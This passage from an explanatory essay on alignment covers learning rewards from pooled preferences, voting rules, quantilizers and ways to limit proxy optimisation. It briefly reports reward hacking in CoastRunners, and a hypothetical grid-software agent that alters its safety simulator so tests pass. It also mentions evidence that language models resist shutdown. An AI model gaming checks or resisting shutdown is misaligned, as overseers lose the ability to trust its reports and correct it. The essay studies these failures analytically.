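Uncertainty about the right view brings back the problem of Ann's and Ben's scales. Suppose we set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view. Someone who splits her confidence equally between one view on which value is unlimited and two on which it is limited should then be roughly indifferent between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 53% chance of the best future and a 47% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this way of setting the scales because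 they find one of its implications absurd. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than previously thought. For choices whose size was already known, this discovery would have cut the unlimited view's influence to less than a billionth of what it had been. Other methods of setting the scales avoid this result but can favour different choices. One of their examples compares a safe option, with a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, to a gamble with a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Setting extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 strongly favours the safe option, giving every view the same variance slightly favours it, and comparing the views in pairs favours the gamble.

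## Learning one reward function from people's choices

Developers can train a program to infer people's values from their choices instead of writing a utility function by hand. This is how they build reward models. The method seems to avoid the problem that people can't state their values precisely, but it can go wrong both in inferring each person's values from her choices and in combining many people's values into one function.

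### Goals and biases in one person's choices

Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, describes a smart pantry that observes what someone eats. Suppose Ann takes Doritos whenever the pantry offers them. The pantry might infer that she prefers Doritos to fruit. But perhaps she would rather eat fruit and gives in to habit when the Doritos are in front of her. More strangely, she might hate Doritos and always pick the food she likes least. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching her for longer won't show which is right.

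Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make this precise. They use "planner" for whatever turns a person's goals into behaviour, including her skills, habits and biases. A planner and a reward function explain her behaviour if the planner, given that reward function, produces exactly what she does. Any reward function can explain any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data wouldn't solve the problem.

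This is much worse than the freedom to rescale a utility function, because even the direction of Ann's preferences is open.

Scientists usually choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they argue that several absurd explanations of Ann's behaviour are about as simple as any explanation can be. One is that she wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Another is that she is perfectly rational and wants, at every moment, to do exactly what she is doing. Each needs little more than a description of her behaviour, which any full explanation has to contain.

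A sensible explanation also has to describe her biases in detail, and they are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the observer finds a sensible explanation, there is another of about the same length in which she has the opposite goals and pursues them exactly backwards.

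Some of these arguments are stronger than others. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and the claim that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with mostly informal arguments. The problem of the backwards explanation is harder to avoid, because two minus signs add little length to a program in almost any reasonable language.

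People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share "normative assumptions", which don't come from observation. They compare this to David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Asking Ann what she wants doesn't remove the need for such assumptions, because her answer is also behaviour, and anyone interpreting it has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants. People's reports of their values can also change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

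Designers of reward models assume that people usually choose what they prefer, and that mistakes become rarer as the difference between the options grows. This rules out absurd explanations of people's choices, but it makes systematic errors look like preferences. According to Stanford, doctors' prescribing patterns change over the day as they get tired. People who compare AI answers for hours may get tired too, and a reward model that gives every choice equal weight will include the effects of tiredness in its estimate of their values.

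### If there is no true utility function

Armstrong and Mindermann's result leaves open whether one of the explanations is correct, and a more radical view is that none of them is. People are physical systems, and describing someone as an agent with goals, beliefs and biases is one useful way of summarising what her brain does. Several such descriptions may fit equally well, even for an observer who knows the exact state of her brain. In that case, no hidden fact makes one of them correct, so it makes no sense to ask how probable each one is.

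The usual Goodhart worry about systems that learn values is that the learned function will miss true value, because very few functions capture it. If there is no true value to capture, we can only compare the learned function with others that fit people's behaviour about as well. Proofs that a proxy diverges from true value would then show that these functions diverge from one another.

An outcome can still be a failure, most clearly when every sensible description of what people wanted agrees that it is. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a program that its developers trained to get a high score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. It never finished the course, because it had found a way to score by crashing round in circles. No reasonable account of what its developers wanted includes that. If we treat their values as a set of utility functions, as in the discussion of incomparability, we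 can count an outcome as a failure if every function in the set ranks some available alternative higher.

A system can also interpret people in ways they reject. Ann might object to a pantry that treats all her snacking as a considered preference, even if this predicts her behaviour very well. She has preferences about how others should interpret her and which of her conflicting wants should win, and a system that ignores these preferences fails by her own standards.

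Finally, a system can create conditions in which the idea of a preference stops being useful. Suppose the pantry makes snacks so addictive that Ann eats nothing else. Descriptions of her that agreed about ordinary meals now disagree completely, and it isn't clear that she is still choosing anything. On the radical view, such conditions contain no wonderful outcome that a better learning method would have found, so the sensible policy is to stay where the descriptions mostly agree.

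That policy is difficult to follow, because new technology will take people into unfamiliar conditions anyway. The appeal to Ann's preferences about interpretation is also circular, since the system has to interpret her to find out what they are. Someone who holds the radical view can accept this circularity by arguing that there is no neutral place to start. But the view may matter less than it seems to, because even if many descriptions of Ann fit, nearly all the sensible ones imply that she doesn't want to starve.

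### Fitting one reward to many people

To train a reward model, developers usually ask many raters to compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. They pool the choices and fit the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a rater picks A over B as 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))), where *r* is an answer's reward. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 88%. Training searches for the rewards that make the raters' choices most probable. When there are only two answers, the best fit makes the predicted share of votes equal to the actual share, so the gap in reward is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's votes to B's.

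Inferring the strength of a preference from how often an answer is chosen makes sense for one person who makes random mistakes. If she picks answer A over answer B 60% of the time, she probably thinks they are almost equally good. When 60% of a crowd picks A, everyone may be nearly indifferent, or most people may slightly prefer A while the rest strongly dislike it. The reward model has no information about who made which choice, so it treats these cases alike.

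Suppose 60% of people value A at 1 and B at 0.9, and the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone chooses the option they value more, A gets 60% of the votes, so its reward is higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But the average utility of A is only 0.6, compared with 0.94 for B. A system that maximises the reward gives everyone A, which leaves each person in the majority 0.1 better off than B would, and each person in the minority 1 worse off.

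The usual penalty for moving away from the original language model can make the result less extreme. Suppose the original model gives A and B equally often, for an average utility of 0.77. With a penalty weight of 1, the optimal model gives A 60% of the time and average utility falls to 0.74. With a weight of 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time and average utility falls to 0.61. Stronger optimisation therefore makes people worse off on average and almost eliminates B, the minority's preferred answer.

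A better analysis of the same votes wouldn't help, because different utilities can produce the same votes but make a different option best. Suppose instead that the majority value A at 1 and B at 0, and the minority value A at 0.9 and B at 1. The votes still split 60 to 40, but A has an average utility of 0.96 and B has 0.4, so A is now the right answer.

Raters' mistakes can help because their frequency contains information about how strongly people feel. Suppose each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the rewards replaced by her own utilities multiplied by a number *β*. A higher *β* means fewer mistakes. In the original example, A gets about 38% of the votes if *β* is 5, 44% if it is 10 and 53% if it is 20. The majority barely care which answer they get, so they often pick B by accident, while the minority hardly ever pick A. If raters made no mistakes, their choices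 would not contain this information.

### A hidden voting rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything, such as a rater's identity or the instructions she was following, that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model. They prove that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often and the data is unlimited, the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average share of the votes against the other answers.

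At the best fit, an answer's predicted share of the votes, averaged over its opponents, must equal its actual average share, because otherwise raising or lowering its reward would improve the fit. An answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted share against every opponent, so ranking answers by reward is the same as ranking them by average share.

With only two answers, the Borda count is a majority vote, which is why A won. With more answers, the result depends on the whole list. Suppose we add an answer C. The majority rank A first, B second and C last, while the minority rank B first, C second and A last. A gets 60% of the votes against each of the others. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so it wins with an average of 70% to A's 60%.

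The extra answer helps here because the minority put A two places below B, while the majority put B one place below A. The gaps are a rough sign of how strongly each group feels, but they depend on which answers are available. If the majority had ranked C between A and B, and the minority had ranked it last, A would have won by 80% to 40%. The Borda count therefore violates Arrow's condition that the group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two.

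The result also depends on which pairs of answers raters see. In the version where B won, the fitted reward favours A again if raters compare A with B nine times as often as they compare either of them with C. The Stanford chapter warns that real projects may show raters more long or controversial answers, and that different groups of raters may judge different pairs. The chapter also links the Borda count to direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. For this method, the count gives more weight to comparisons with answers that the original model writes often.

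Raters can sometimes gain by lying. In the version where B won, the majority could claim to prefer C to B. B's average share would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win with 60%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify a case where the Borda count ranks answers by average utility. In this case, each person's utility for an answer is the average for that answer plus a random deviation, and the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, such as a normal or uniform distribution. The example of A and B doesn't meet this condition, because people disagree sharply about A and hardly at all about B.

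To test the theory, they simulated choices between options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 is always worth its own number. An option of 0.8 or above is worth twice its number in half of the choices and nothing in the other half. An option's average utility therefore equals its number, so option 1 is best. But an option just below 0.8 gets about 90% of the votes on average, while option 1 gets about 55%. The fitted reward closely followed the Borda count and diverged from average utility, as the theory predicts. Choosing the option with the highest Borda count would lose about a fifth of the attainable average utility.

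The Borda count scores an answer by its rank among a person's options, so it gives little extra weight to very strong feelings. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains an assistant to help students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on all customers' pooled choices teaches the assistant to mention the grant less, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need it to afford college. Giving strong feelings more weight would help those students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, which is the problem of utility monsters.

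Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that developers who pool people's choices to avoid deciding moral questions themselves only move those decisions elsewhere, often where they are harder to see. Someone still has to decide whose choices count, how to measure them and how to combine them. One of their examples is a moderation system deciding whether to remove the famous photograph of a girl fleeing a napalm attack. The photograph documents the horrors of war, but the girl is naked, and she is still alive as an adult. A system trained on people's verdicts would still weigh these considerations, even if nobody had chosen the weights. This is a good objection to using an aggregation rule without deliberately choosing it, but not to the Borda count in particular, since any other rule would also be a moral choice.

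### Pooling two values instead of two groups

The hidden context can also be the value that raters were asked to judge. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied this with HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic. Raters picked the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on all the comparisons. They then gave each model pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to trick a language model into doing something harmful. They also tested how often each model agreed with human raters about which answers to ordinary questions were more helpful.

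| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model was a reasonable compromise on average. It kept most of the first model's accuracy on helpfulness, where the model trained only on harmlessness did no better than chance. But when the two values conflicted, the pooled model still scored the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time, because a harmful answer is often more "helpful" than a refusal.

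Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer. Using one version, they estimated that hidden context caused 47% of the variation in scores when the helpfulness and harmlessness data were pooled, compared with 11% for the helpfulness data alone and 23% for the harmlessness data alone. Developers can use such a range to detect disagreement that a single score would hide. In another version, judging answers by the low end of the range reduced the preference for harmful answers to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness.

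This is good evidence that adding up two sets of judgements can hide a conflict between values. It isn't direct evidence about conflicts between groups of people, because the two halves of the data came from different instructions.

### How large the loss can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far pooled training can fall short in the worst case. They define distortion as the highest attainable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves. In the original example of A and B, the distortion is 0.94/0.6, or about 1.57.

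They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the same *β*. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below (*β*/2)(1 + *e*^−*β*)/(1 − *e*^−*β*), even with unlimited raters. They prove that the distortion is at most the square of this number for a reward model trained without a limit on how far the language model can move. The table converts these figures into shares of the best attainable average utility.

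| *β* | How often a person picks an answer worth 0.2 more to her | Most that any method can guarantee | Proven guarantee for a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 92% | 85% |
| 5 | 73% | 39% | 16% |
| 10 | 88% | 20% | 4% |

As an example of the first limit, suppose *β* is 5. One answer has a utility of 1 for 20% of people and 0 for everyone else. Every other answer has a utility of 0.1 for the 80% and 0 for the 20%. The special answer has an average utility of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. But the 80% often make mistakes between answers they value about equally, so the votes in every comparison split almost exactly in half. A method that uses only the votes cannot identify the special answer and will usually pick one of the others.

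The loss can be much larger when training has to keep the language model close to the original. Suppose *β* is 10 and there are three answers. Almost everyone values *a* at 0.1, *b* at 0 and *c* at 1, but one person in a thousand values *b* at 1 and the others at 0. Almost every comparison shown to raters includes *c*. Against *c*, *b* wins about 0.10% of the time and *a* only about 0.06%, so *b* gets the higher reward. If the original model almost never writes *c*, training can't move it far enough to make *c* common. Training then favors *b* over *a*, even though *b*'s average utility is a hundredth of *a*'s.

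Gölz and colleagues prove that in cases like this the distortion can grow exponentially with *β*. If the two answers in a comparison are not chosen independently, the distortion may have no limit even for a fixed *β*. Nash learning from human feedback, a method based on a different voting rule, achieves the best possible guarantee in every case they consider.

The same problem could affect public rankings of AI systems. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models, fits one Bradley–Terry formula to everyone's votes. For large *β*, the top-ranked model could in theory be about *β* times less useful to the average user than another model on the list. Gölz and colleagues are also concerned that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, because the result can depend heavily on which pairs people see.

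These are worst cases that Gölz and colleagues constructed, so they don't predict how much real systems lose. The results also assume that different people's utilities are on a common scale, which requires the interpersonal comparisons that Harsanyi defended. Much of the difficulty comes from having few choices from each person. If one person made the same comparisons many times, and her mistakes were independent, a program could recover her utilities apart from their zero point.

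### When one reward is good enough

The simplest defence of a shared reward is that people often agree. If everyone ranks the answers the same way, the Borda count gives that ranking, and maximising the reward gives people what they want most. Nobody wants an assistant to get basic facts wrong, so pooling everyone's judgements about accuracy probably loses very little.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove that their method comes close to the best attainable average utility for a group whose members roughly agree. Here, rough agreement means that some fixed mix of answers gives the members almost as much utility as their individual favourites would. The guarantee applies to a form of Nash learning, so it doesn't automatically cover an ordinary reward model.

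When people disagree, developers can sometimes help by telling the system more about each user. Suppose the system in the original example knows which group a user belongs to. It can then give A to the majority and B to the minority, for an average utility of 1, compared with 0.94 from giving everyone B. The system can still maximise a single reward function, as long as the function takes both the user and the answer as inputs. A reward function that ignores the user resembles a subset proxy, and adding the user as an input corrects it.

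Brodkey and colleagues tested this with ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They treated the ratings as utilities, generated one error-free comparison for each person in the training data, and evaluated each method on people they had left out. One of their six overlapping groups contained everyone, and others were defined by characteristics such as age, coffee expertise and working from home. For each method, they found the group that did worst compared with the best fixed mix of coffees for that group. The average distortion for the worst group was 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning, 1.12 when coffees were chosen uniformly at random, and 1.08 when Nash learning could take account of group membership.

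Pooled learning was worse for the worst-off group than choosing at random. It raised average welfare across the population but lowered it for several groups. However, Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly because their preferences differed from the average, so the typical gap between groups may be smaller.

The results were different when almost everyone disliked some of the options. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 characters and rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" as each of them. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.36 with ordinary Nash learning, 1.07 with information about groups and 1.74 with random choice. Random choice did badly partly because two of the answers were false and hardly any of the simulated users preferred them. Even a method that ignored group differences learned to avoid those answers.

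Neither study trained a language model on people's preferences, and the second used no human ratings. They show that pooling can harm some groups, but they don't measure how much it harms the users of real assistants or narrows the views those assistants express. Gölz and colleagues cite a 2024 argument by Chakraborty and colleagues that training on human feedback may follow a majority and ignore a minority. The size of that effect in a deployed system would depend on who the raters were, which answers they compared and how strongly the developers optimised the reward.

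Giving the system context about users helps only if the context is related to their preferences. Brodkey and colleagues prove that otherwise the worst-case limit is the same as for a single shared answer. The most useful facts may also be private. A student may want advice about grants without telling a company how much her parents earn.

Some preferences are about what other people get, and personalised answers can't satisfy those. Stanford gives the example of someone who doesn't want anybody to see instructions for building a bomb. Giving her a harmless answer doesn't satisfy that preference if her neighbour still gets the instructions.

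Amartya Sen showed that such preferences can conflict with personal freedom. In his example, at most one of two men, a prude and a lewd man, will read a controversial book. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Respecting each man's choice about his own reading means ranking nobody reading the book above the prude reading it, and the lewd man reading it above nobody reading it. A consistent ranking must then put the lewd man reading it above the prude reading it, although both men prefer the opposite.

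## Ways to limit the loss

A town council that can't write down everything it values can keep its imperfect formula and follow it less strictly, or it can combine people's interests differently.

Suppose the council has 10,000 drafts for its empty plot, all from architects it trusts. Of these, 5,000 are dull and have a true value of 0, 4,999 are good and have a true value of 1, and one has a true value of −100 because it would divert a stream into the neighbours' cellars. The council's formula scores the dull and good drafts correctly, but it leaves out drainage and gives the disastrous draft a 3, so the council would flood the cellars if it built the draft with the highest score.

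### Quantilizers

In 2016 the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to a maximiser. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what careful humans usually do, and picks an action at random from its top-scoring fraction *q*. The architects' drafts can serve as the trusted distribution here.

| How the council picks a draft | Average true value |
|---|---|
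| At random from all drafts | 0.49 |
| At random from the top 50% | 0.98 |
| At random from the top 10% | 0.90 |
| At random from the top 1% | −0.01 |
| The highest score | −100 |

If harm is never negative, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability multiplied by its harm. Actions in the top fraction *q* become 1/*q* times as likely as they were in the trusted distribution, and all others become impossible, so no term in the sum grows by more than a factor of 1/*q*. With *q* at 1%, the limit is 100 times the trusted distribution's expected harm. The drafts reach this limit exactly. The flood adds 100/10,000, or 0.01, to the expected harm of a random draft, and 100/100, or 1, to that of a random draft from the top 1%.

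The limit applies to every kind of harm, including kinds that nobody has thought of. The council doesn't need to know that drainage matters, as long as its architects' drafts would rarely cause floods. But if 1% of their drafts would flood the cellars, the limit at *q* = 1% allows the probability of a flood to be as high as 100%. A quantilizer also reproduces any harm that is routine in the trusted distribution. If every architect ignores the same resident's interests, every draft in the top 1% will ignore them too.

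The usual penalty on KL divergence gives no comparable protection, because the divergence is an average and can stay small while one kind of action becomes far more likely. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed rewards, a language model could raise the probability of a kind of answer from one in a billion to one in a hundred with a divergence of only about 0.15. A quantilizer with *q* at 1% has a much larger divergence, about 4.6, but the probability that it produces such an answer is at most one in ten million. Best-of-*n* sampling does have a limit like the quantilizer's. The expected harm of the chosen answer is at most *n* times that of a single sampled answer, because it can't exceed the expected total harm of all *n* answers.

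The main drawback is that the same factor limits the benefits. If one draft in a million were brilliant, a quantilizer with *q* at 1% would pick it at most once in 10,000 attempts. The limit can also become useless over a series of decisions. A system that makes ten decisions, each with *q* at 1%, could make a particular series up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as before. The system could instead pick at random from the top 1% of complete ten-step plans, which keeps the factor at 100, but this requires a trusted distribution of complete plans.

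Someone also has to choose *q*. In the table, picking from the top half is best, but the council would have to know how many drafts were disastrous to work this out. A quantilizer still optimizes a single objective, only less strongly.

### Aspiration-based agents

An aspiration-based agent tries to reach a target instead of maximising a quantity. This resembles what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, where people look for an option that is good enough. If the council asks for a draft that scores exactly 1, it is sure to get a good one, but if it asks for a 3, it gets one that floods the cellars. If it asks for a score of at least 1 and picks at random among the drafts that qualify, the average true value is 0.98.

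A target doesn't determine how the agent should reach it. In Neth's example, true value is the sum of happiness and beauty. Suppose both start at 3. An agent with a happiness target of 3.5 can reach it while leaving beauty at 3, for a true value of 6.5, or while letting beauty fall to zero, for a true value of 3.5. Designers therefore need a further rule, such as changing as little as possible or choosing at random among the ways to reach the target. That rule is another objective, and it may also leave something out.

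An agent with a modest target can still end up maximising. If it tries to be as certain as possible of reaching the target, it is maximising a probability, so it may keep acquiring resources to raise its chances from 99.9% to 99.99%. Designers can avoid this by asking only for a specified expected score.

A limited target gives up the value that a higher one would have brought, and setting it well takes knowledge that designers may lack. Any happiness target between 3 and 4 can be met in a world at least as good as the starting one, where happiness and beauty are both 3, but reaching the maximum of 4.25 requires giving up all the beauty. Designers who knew where to set the target would already know a good deal about how much beauty matters.

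### Stopping and revising

Neth suggests "chill optimization", in which people build the best proxy they can and start optimising it. They need an overall sense of whether things are getting better or worse, but they don't need to measure true value. If things get worse, they stop, look for a better proxy and start again.

In the world of happiness and beauty, people who stopped the optimiser as soon as it began to give up beauty would have a true value of about 6.58, nearly all of the attainable 6.64. Neth doesn't claim that the method always improves on the starting point, because true value may fall from the first step.

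A more ambitious version, from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, changes the proxy before any harm occurs. At each stage, the proxy includes the attribute that adds the most true value per unit of resources and the one that adds the least, and the optimiser holds everything else constant. In a rough version applied to their recommendation system, revenue and engagement quality start at 2, and diversity and well-being start at 6. In the first stage, the system trades well-being for revenue until both are about 5.5. In the second, it trades diversity for quality until both are about 4.5. Two more stages bring all four to 5, for the maximum true value of 20.

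Neth objects that this method requires measuring every attribute and how much each one matters, and that people use proxies because they can't do this. The method also relies on the compactness condition, which he rejects.

Stopping and revising needs much less information, but Neth thinks even that may be hard to get. The effects of a policy can take years to appear. True value may also fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, in which case stopping would end something useful. Institutions may have legal reasons to carry on with a failing measure. For AI systems, the method assumes people can switch them off. Neth mentions some evidence that language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still considers the off switch an easier problem than finding the right proxy for every situation.

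The method also fails when the loss is sudden. The council would learn about the drainage problem only after building the draft, and revising the formula then wouldn't undo the flooding in the cellars.

People's sense of how things are going is itself a proxy for true value. If a system can influence that sense, people may let it keep running while things get worse. They may also fail to stop it when the losses fall on people who aren't consulted. Neth considers using several proxies and requiring good results on all of them, which helps if at least one proxy covers the neglected value.

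### Limited capability and Goldilocks' law

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how capable an agent can become before an imperfect objective makes it dangerous. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its objective depends on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts down to protect itself when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The number of outages falls, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. An agent that took random actions would be very unlikely to do this, since it could hardly write code that anyone would accept.

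In one model, a designer gives an agent a function that scores outcomes, and the agent finds the best way to raise the score in its actual surroundings. There is a proven lower limit on how much information about true value the function must contain to be safe. This limit is the product of two numbers. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The second grows as it becomes harder to know in advance which outcomes will be possible, because the designer then has to identify many safe outcomes in case the first few are out of reach.

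How worrying this is depends on the figures assumed. In the simplest version of the model, suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, and the agent must produce a safe outcome at least half the time. The function then needs at least four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure by supposing that describing one safe outcome takes terabytes and that the designer needs millions or billions of such outcomes.

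The proof also assumes, unrealistically, that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. Someone who knows that one blackout is bad can tell that a similar one would be too. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to agents that generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. They argue that the limit could remain enormous, and leave other kinds of generalisation for later work.

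They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However little information the designer can provide, there is some proxy that, at some level of optimisation pressure, does better than acting without any information. This requires that the best uninformed policies are not all equally good in practice. The theorem does not show that every imperfect proxy becomes useful at the right pressure.

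In the theorem, the agent maximises *λ* times its expected score, minus the KL divergence from a starting distribution, so a higher *λ* means more pressure. Under this method, the council would choose each draft with probability proportional to *e*^(*λ* × score). The average true value is 0.49 when *λ* is 0, the same as picking at random. It rises to 0.62 when *λ* is 1, then falls to −0.08 when *λ* is 2 and about −6.3 when *λ* is 3. The best quantilizer in the table does better because it only doubles the disastrous draft's probability, whereas setting *λ* to 1 multiplies it by about eleven.

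Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting an agent's capability limits the good it can do. They suggest that an agent could instead keep learning what people want by asking about outcomes it is unsure of and taking feedback as it works. Their theorems don't cover this approach, which resembles stopping and revising, because the theorems assume that the designer fixes the function at the start.

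### The product and minimum rules

The council might limit the loss by combining people's interests differently, even if it optimises as hard as before. Ann's and Ben's utilities are 1 and 0 for the park, 0.4 and 0.5 for the compromise, and 0 and 1 for the shops. Multiplying them gives 0 for the park, 0.2 for the compromise and 0 for the shops. Taking the lower of the two gives 0, 0.4 and 0. The compromise scores highest under both rules, though it ranked last under the sum. The product rule comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, and the minimum rule is associated with Rawls.

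Harsanyi's premises exclude this choice, so each rule must violate one of them. A coin flip between the park and the shops gives Ann and Ben an expected utility of 0.5 each. If the council multiplies expected utilities, the flip scores 0.25 and beats the compromise. The council then prefers the flip to either of its possible results, which violates the independence axiom. If the council multiplies utilities only after the coin has landed, the flip always scores 0 and the compromise wins. This violates unanimity, since the flip is better for Ann and just as good for Ben. The minimum rule has the same problem.

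The product rule doesn't need a common scale. Doubling Ann's utilities doubles all three products, so their order stays the same, whereas under the sum it made the park win. But the product rule does need a zero point for each person, which in bargaining theory is what that person gets if there is no agreement. Suppose that without an agreement the plot would become a rubbish dump, which both Ann and Ben rate 10 units below the worst of the three options. From that zero point, the products are 110 for the park, 109.2 for the compromise and 110 for the shops, so the compromise comes last again. In this example, the product rule favours the compromise only if the zero point is less than 2 units below each person's worst option.

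Using the minimum rule requires comparing how well off people are. Suppose Ann is generally better off than Ben, and we add 1 to each of her utilities to reflect this. The minimums become 0 for the park, 0.5 for the compromise and 1 for the shops, so the council chooses the shops, which Ben prefers. If the council misjudges who is worse off, it will help the wrong person.

A utility monster dominates a sum by gaining enormously, but the product and minimum rules can be dominated by people who have very little. Raising someone's utility from 0.001 to 0.002 doubles the product, so it can justify cutting someone else's from 1 to 0.51. The minimum rule is more extreme, since the same gain for the worst-off person would justify cutting a thousand other people from 1 to 0.002.

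People can exploit this by lying. Suppose Ben gets 0.1 from the park instead of 0. The compromise still wins under both rules if Ann is honest. If she claims the compromise is worth only 0.05 to her, its product falls to 0.025 and its minimum to 0.05. The park then wins with a score of 0.1 under both rules, and Ann gets her favourite option.

Both rules still have a single objective. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, maximising the product of people's utilities is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. This gives each person's utility steeply diminishing returns, so pushing anyone in the product close to zero lowers the objective sharply. People left out of the product are no better protected than they would be under a sum.

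### What people call the best compromise

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested which rule fits people's intuitions. They asked American adults to imagine a local health department choosing between three proposals that would affect three groups of equal size. The proposals could shorten waiting times or journeys, lengthen lives or reduce the cost of a medical visit. For instance, one proposal would save the groups $1, $101 and $101 per visit, and another would save each group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

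Many participants also saw charts. An area chart showed the sum as the total area of a proposal's bars, and a volume chart showed the product as the volume of a box. The table gives the results for scenarios with savings or other gains of 1, 51 or 101.

| Charts | Chose the product's option when the rules disagreed | Chose the sum's option when the rules disagreed | Chose the shared option when the rules agreed |
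|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |

Support for the product was strongest among people who saw only the area chart. That chart should have made the sum more attractive, so the charts probably didn't create the preference for the product. When the rules disagreed, 29% of people without charts chose an option that neither rule recommended, which suggests they found the bare numbers hard to follow. Moore and colleagues also compared the product with the minimum and with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality. Where the rules disagreed, people again mostly preferred the product's choice.

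This is good evidence that people don't judge compromises by adding up gains, but it is weaker evidence about which policy they think is best. Moore and colleagues asked for the "best compromise", a phrase that suggests giving everyone something. They also multiplied gains measured from a low starting point. If each group had already been saving $100 and the rule counted those savings too, the unequal proposal would have had the larger product. The people who preferred equal gains may not have been thinking in terms of products, and Moore and colleagues leave open how participants reached their answers.

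In experiments by Justin Bruner and by Norman Frohlich and colleagues, people chose a larger total over a better result for the worst-off person. At least in some settings, people seem to reject both maximizing only the total and maximizing only the worst-off person's result.

The sum and product rules seldom disagreed in the existing data that Moore and colleagues examined. They gave different answers in 1,521 of 98,694 moral dilemmas from one dataset (about 1.5%) and 89 of 12,600 from another (0.7%). When the researchers drew outcomes at random from the full range from 1 to 101, the rules disagreed 17% of the time. A council that compares three ordinary proposals may therefore get the same answer from either rule, while a system that searches through unusual options will find more cases where they differ.

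### Moral parliaments

A moral parliament applies bargaining to ethical theories instead of people. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how probable it seems, and the delegates negotiate and vote. Suppose someone gives the average formula in population ethics a probability of 99% and the total formula 1%. Adding the formulas' weighted scores lets the total formula determine the result, because its numbers are so much larger. In a parliament with 100 delegates, the total formula has one vote, whatever the size of its numbers.

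That delegate could lose every vote, which seems unfair if some decisions matter enormously under the total formula and very little under the average one. Delegates could trade votes to solve this. The parliament could also choose by lottery, with each proposal's chance equal to its share of the votes. A faction with 1% of the votes would win 1% of the time, so the majority would have a reason to offer it something for its support. According to Moore and colleagues, Toby Newberry and Toby Ord defend an agreement-based approach and note that the product rule shares many of that approach's virtues. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt prefer the sum and criticise the product rule as too conservative.

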